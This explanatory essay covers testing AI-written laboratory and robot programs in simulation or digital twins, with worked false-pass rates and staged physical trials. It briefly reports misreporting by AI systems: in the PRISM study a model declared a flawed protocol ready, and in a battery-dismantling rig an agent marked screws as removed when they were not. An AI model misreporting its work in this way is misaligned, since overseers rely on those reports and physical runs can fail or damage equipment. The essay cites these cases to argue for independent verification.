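SemaPLC runs its programs during development and repairs those that give the wrong output. In a test with one language model, adding this step to the system's other checks raised the dynamic score, which is based on running the programs, from 43.7 to 54.1. The static score, which is based on checking the program text, rose only from 77.8 to 78.0.

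These results have limits too. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC's dynamic score was only 1.8 points above that of Agents4PLC, and Tu and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. The dynamic score also excludes outputs named as alarms or faults, which are important for safety. No machinery was attached to the controller, so the test could not reveal mechanical faults such as a sticking valve. Tu and colleagues leave final acceptance to plant tests and engineers.

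### A protocol that left the seal on

A digital twin adds a model of the machinery. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that writes protocols for a group of laboratory robots. One agent finds a published procedure, and others plan, criticise and correct the liquid-handling steps. A language model then turns the steps into robot commands. The laboratory's usual control software runs these commands on a twin built in NVIDIA's Omniverse instead of on the real robots. If the twin detects a collision, a missing plate or a position out of reach, the language model receives a description of the error and revises the protocol.

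The main test was a qPCR protocol, which copies a DNA sequence and measures the copies by fluorescence. On their first attempt, five of six language models wrote protocols that inserted a plate into the thermocycler and the plate reader without opening them first. The digital twin detected the errors, and every model produced a passing protocol within three rounds.

Hsu and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder task with two plates and asked it to check its own work without the twin. The model said the protocol was ready when it still pushed plates into closed devices. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

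One of the six protocols that passed was a false pass, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate before the fluorescence reading. The twin reported no error because a robot can put a sealed plate into a reader without hitting anything, but a researcher noticed the omission.

The Argonne team then ran a qPCR protocol on the real robots. The prompts called for two wells with template DNA and two control wells without it. The test wells gave a strong signal, the controls stayed at baseline, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got by hand. This is direct evidence that one protocol achieved its purpose, but four wells can't show how often a clean simulation leads to a good run.

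The evidence is weaker for the other protocol, Cell Painting, which stains parts of cells with fluorescent dyes. Every model's version passed in the twin on the first attempt and an expert reviewed the steps, but nobody ran the protocol physically because the laboratory had no automated plate washer or suitable imaging system. According to Hsu and colleagues, most of the difficulty lies in the liquid handling, which the planning agents had already worked out. The protocol passed easily partly because the twin doesn't model liquids, chemistry or biology, which left the hardest steps out of the simulation.

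### From a simulated scene to a real robot

Some robotics studies run the same tasks in simulation and on hardware. In *Agentic RSR*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had one agent reconstruct 18 real workspaces from video and another write a program for a task in each, such as closing a drawer or stacking two bowls. The programs solved 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation, and eight of those also succeeded on the real robot.

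Two false passes in ten would be a rate of 20%, but with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The agent could also look again, retry or change its approach, which may have saved some runs that would have failed under a fixed program like the bench's.

The reconstructed scenes were approximate. Their depths differed by about 8 cm on average from an estimate made from the same video, and an agent made assumptions about which objects could move and how they would behave. A realistic picture is poor evidence that a simulator works. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing AI models that control robots, recommends comparing simulated and real results directly.

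ReSkill, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, is more comparable to a lab procedure because it freezes each program before the real run. Its programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The number of false passes may differ from this gap of ten, because some trials may have failed in simulation and succeeded in reality.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tests AI control of a robot arm, paired each simulated run with a real one. In 57 pairs the simulated run succeeded and the real one failed, while in 10 the simulated run failed and the real one succeeded. One important cause was that the real plastic bin weighed much less than the simulated one, so the arm could easily knock it out of place. One model put an object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones.

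Simulations can underestimate how often a robot will succeed. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates in reconstructed scenes were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than on the robot, but the simulation ranked the competing control models correctly, which makes it useful for choosing between them. However, even a simulation that underestimates success on average can pass a particular program that will fail on the robot.

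In one case from Li and colleagues' survey, a replay of recorded data appeared to support a new controller for a robotic endoscope. In physical tests, all 16 attempts to insert the endoscope failed and ended in an emergency stop.

### Foam, wear and a thermometer that reads low

In Genentech's trial, according to Anthropic, Claude kept stirring bubbles into a protein sample and needed guidance to recognise that the errors caused by the foam were physical failures, not software bugs. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone had rehearsed the procedure, but an ordinary dry run would probably have passed it. The example bench would also miss foam, because its carried state only adds up volumes of liquid. It would show 8.5 mL in the vessel even if another 2 mL of foam made it overflow.

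Adding foam to the model would help with that sample, but equipment can also differ from the model in ways unrelated to the chemistry.

| Condition on the bench | What the rehearsal assumes | What could happen | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plate is 3 mm out of place | It is exactly where the setup file puts it | The arm grips the edge and drops the plate | A camera check or a physical trial |
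| Worn tubing makes the pump deliver 10% less | The vessel receives 4.5 mL | The vessel receives 4.05 mL | Weighing the liquid that the pump delivers |
| The thermometer has drifted and reads 3 °C low | The reading is the true temperature | The arm enters when the block is at 43 °C | A second thermometer |

Checking the interlock again just before the arm moves catches a block that cools too slowly, but it doesn't catch a miscalibrated thermometer, because the rehearsal and the real run would both rely on the same wrong calibration. Wear causes a different problem, because a program that passed rehearsal and worked in March could pass again unchanged in June but deliver too little reagent.

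### When a rehearsal replaces another check

A clean rehearsal could make a laboratory less safe if people trust it too much. Suppose 20 of every 100 programs contain a serious fault, and a trial with water catches 90% of them. Two faulty programs then reach real samples. The laboratory adds a rehearsal that catches 75% of the faults, which leaves five. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters what people do next:

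| Checks before the real sample | Faulty programs that reach it |
|---|---|
| Trial with water only | 2 in 100 |
| Rehearsal only | 5 in 100 |
| Rehearsal, then trial with water | 1 in 200 |

The last row assumes the trial catches the same share of the faults that the rehearsal missed. If people skip the trial because the rehearsal was clean, more than twice as many faulty programs get through as before. The objection is therefore a good argument against replacing physical tests with a rehearsal, but a weak argument against rehearsing.

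A better use of a clean rehearsal is to let the program move on to a slightly riskier stage:

| Stage | On the bench | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Nothing moves | Every check passes and someone approves the sheet |
| Physical trial with harmless material | Water replaces the reagent and fills the plate | Volumes, cooling time and the arm's path are within margins set beforehand |
| Supervised run | The real sample and reagent, with someone beside the stop button | The chemist confirms the result and nobody had to intervene |
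| Routine use | Unattended, with a call to a person if a value leaves the rehearsed range | The program stays here until it or the equipment changes |

Water is better than empty labware because it reveals an overfull vessel and gives a realistic cooling time. But it doesn't foam like a protein sample, so a cheap protein solution would be a better substitute for work like Genentech's. A changed program should have another dry run. New pump tubing calls for another physical trial, even though the program stays the same.

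Limits and interlocks should stay active at every stage, even when the vessel contains only water, because the arm can still hit the lid. The robots in the Agentic RSR tests still had limits on movement and workspace, even though the programs had already succeeded in simulation.

Of the four stages, the bench's physical trial and supervised run would each last at least 66 minutes. That is little time for a procedure that will run every night for a year. If a procedure will run only once, the supervised run is also the last, and the laboratory may reasonably skip the water trial if the sample is cheap and nothing in the procedure could hurt anyone or damage the equipment.

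### Counting false passes

Published rates come from other people's robots and tasks, so a laboratory needs to measure its own. A false pass is a clean rehearsal followed by a physical run that is unsafe or fails to achieve its purpose. The basic rate is:

false-pass rate = failed physical runs after a clean rehearsal ÷ all physical runs after a clean rehearsal

For each program, the laboratory should record:

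- the exact program, along with the versions of the rehearsal software and equipment model
- the result of every rehearsal, including those that failed
- the starting conditions of the physical run
- what would count as success, written down before that run
- the measured outcome, with any safety stop or human intervention
- the cause of any failure, and whether the rehearsal had modelled it

If a supervisor stops the pump just before the vessel overflows, the physical run should count as a failure even though nothing spilled. Otherwise, good supervision would make the rehearsal seem more accurate than it is.

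The agent's own report is an unreliable measure of the outcome. In Li and colleagues' tests on a physical rig for dismantling electric-car batteries, 11 of 13 failures on one task occurred because the agent marked screws as removed when they were still in place. For a chemistry procedure, someone could check the outcome by weighing the vessel and having a chemist test the product.

The false-pass rate can fall because the agent writes fewer faulty programs, even if the rehearsal is no better at catching faults. In the invented laboratory, with no false alarms, 85 of 100 programs pass and five of those are faulty, so the rate is 5.9%. If a better agent wrote only four faulty programs in 100, the same rehearsal would catch three. One of the 97 passing programs would then be faulty, a rate of 1.0%, although the rehearsal would still miss a quarter of the faults. The laboratory therefore needs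 to record failed rehearsals as well. It can also plant known faults in test programs and count how many the rehearsal catches.

A small number of runs also leaves the false-pass rate uncertain. If 20 clean rehearsals are followed by 20 good runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, so 20 repeats of one program in an afternoon are much weaker evidence than 20 runs spread over several months, with different programs, tubing and room temperatures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes a way to combine simulated and hardware results that needs 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials for a similarly precise estimate.
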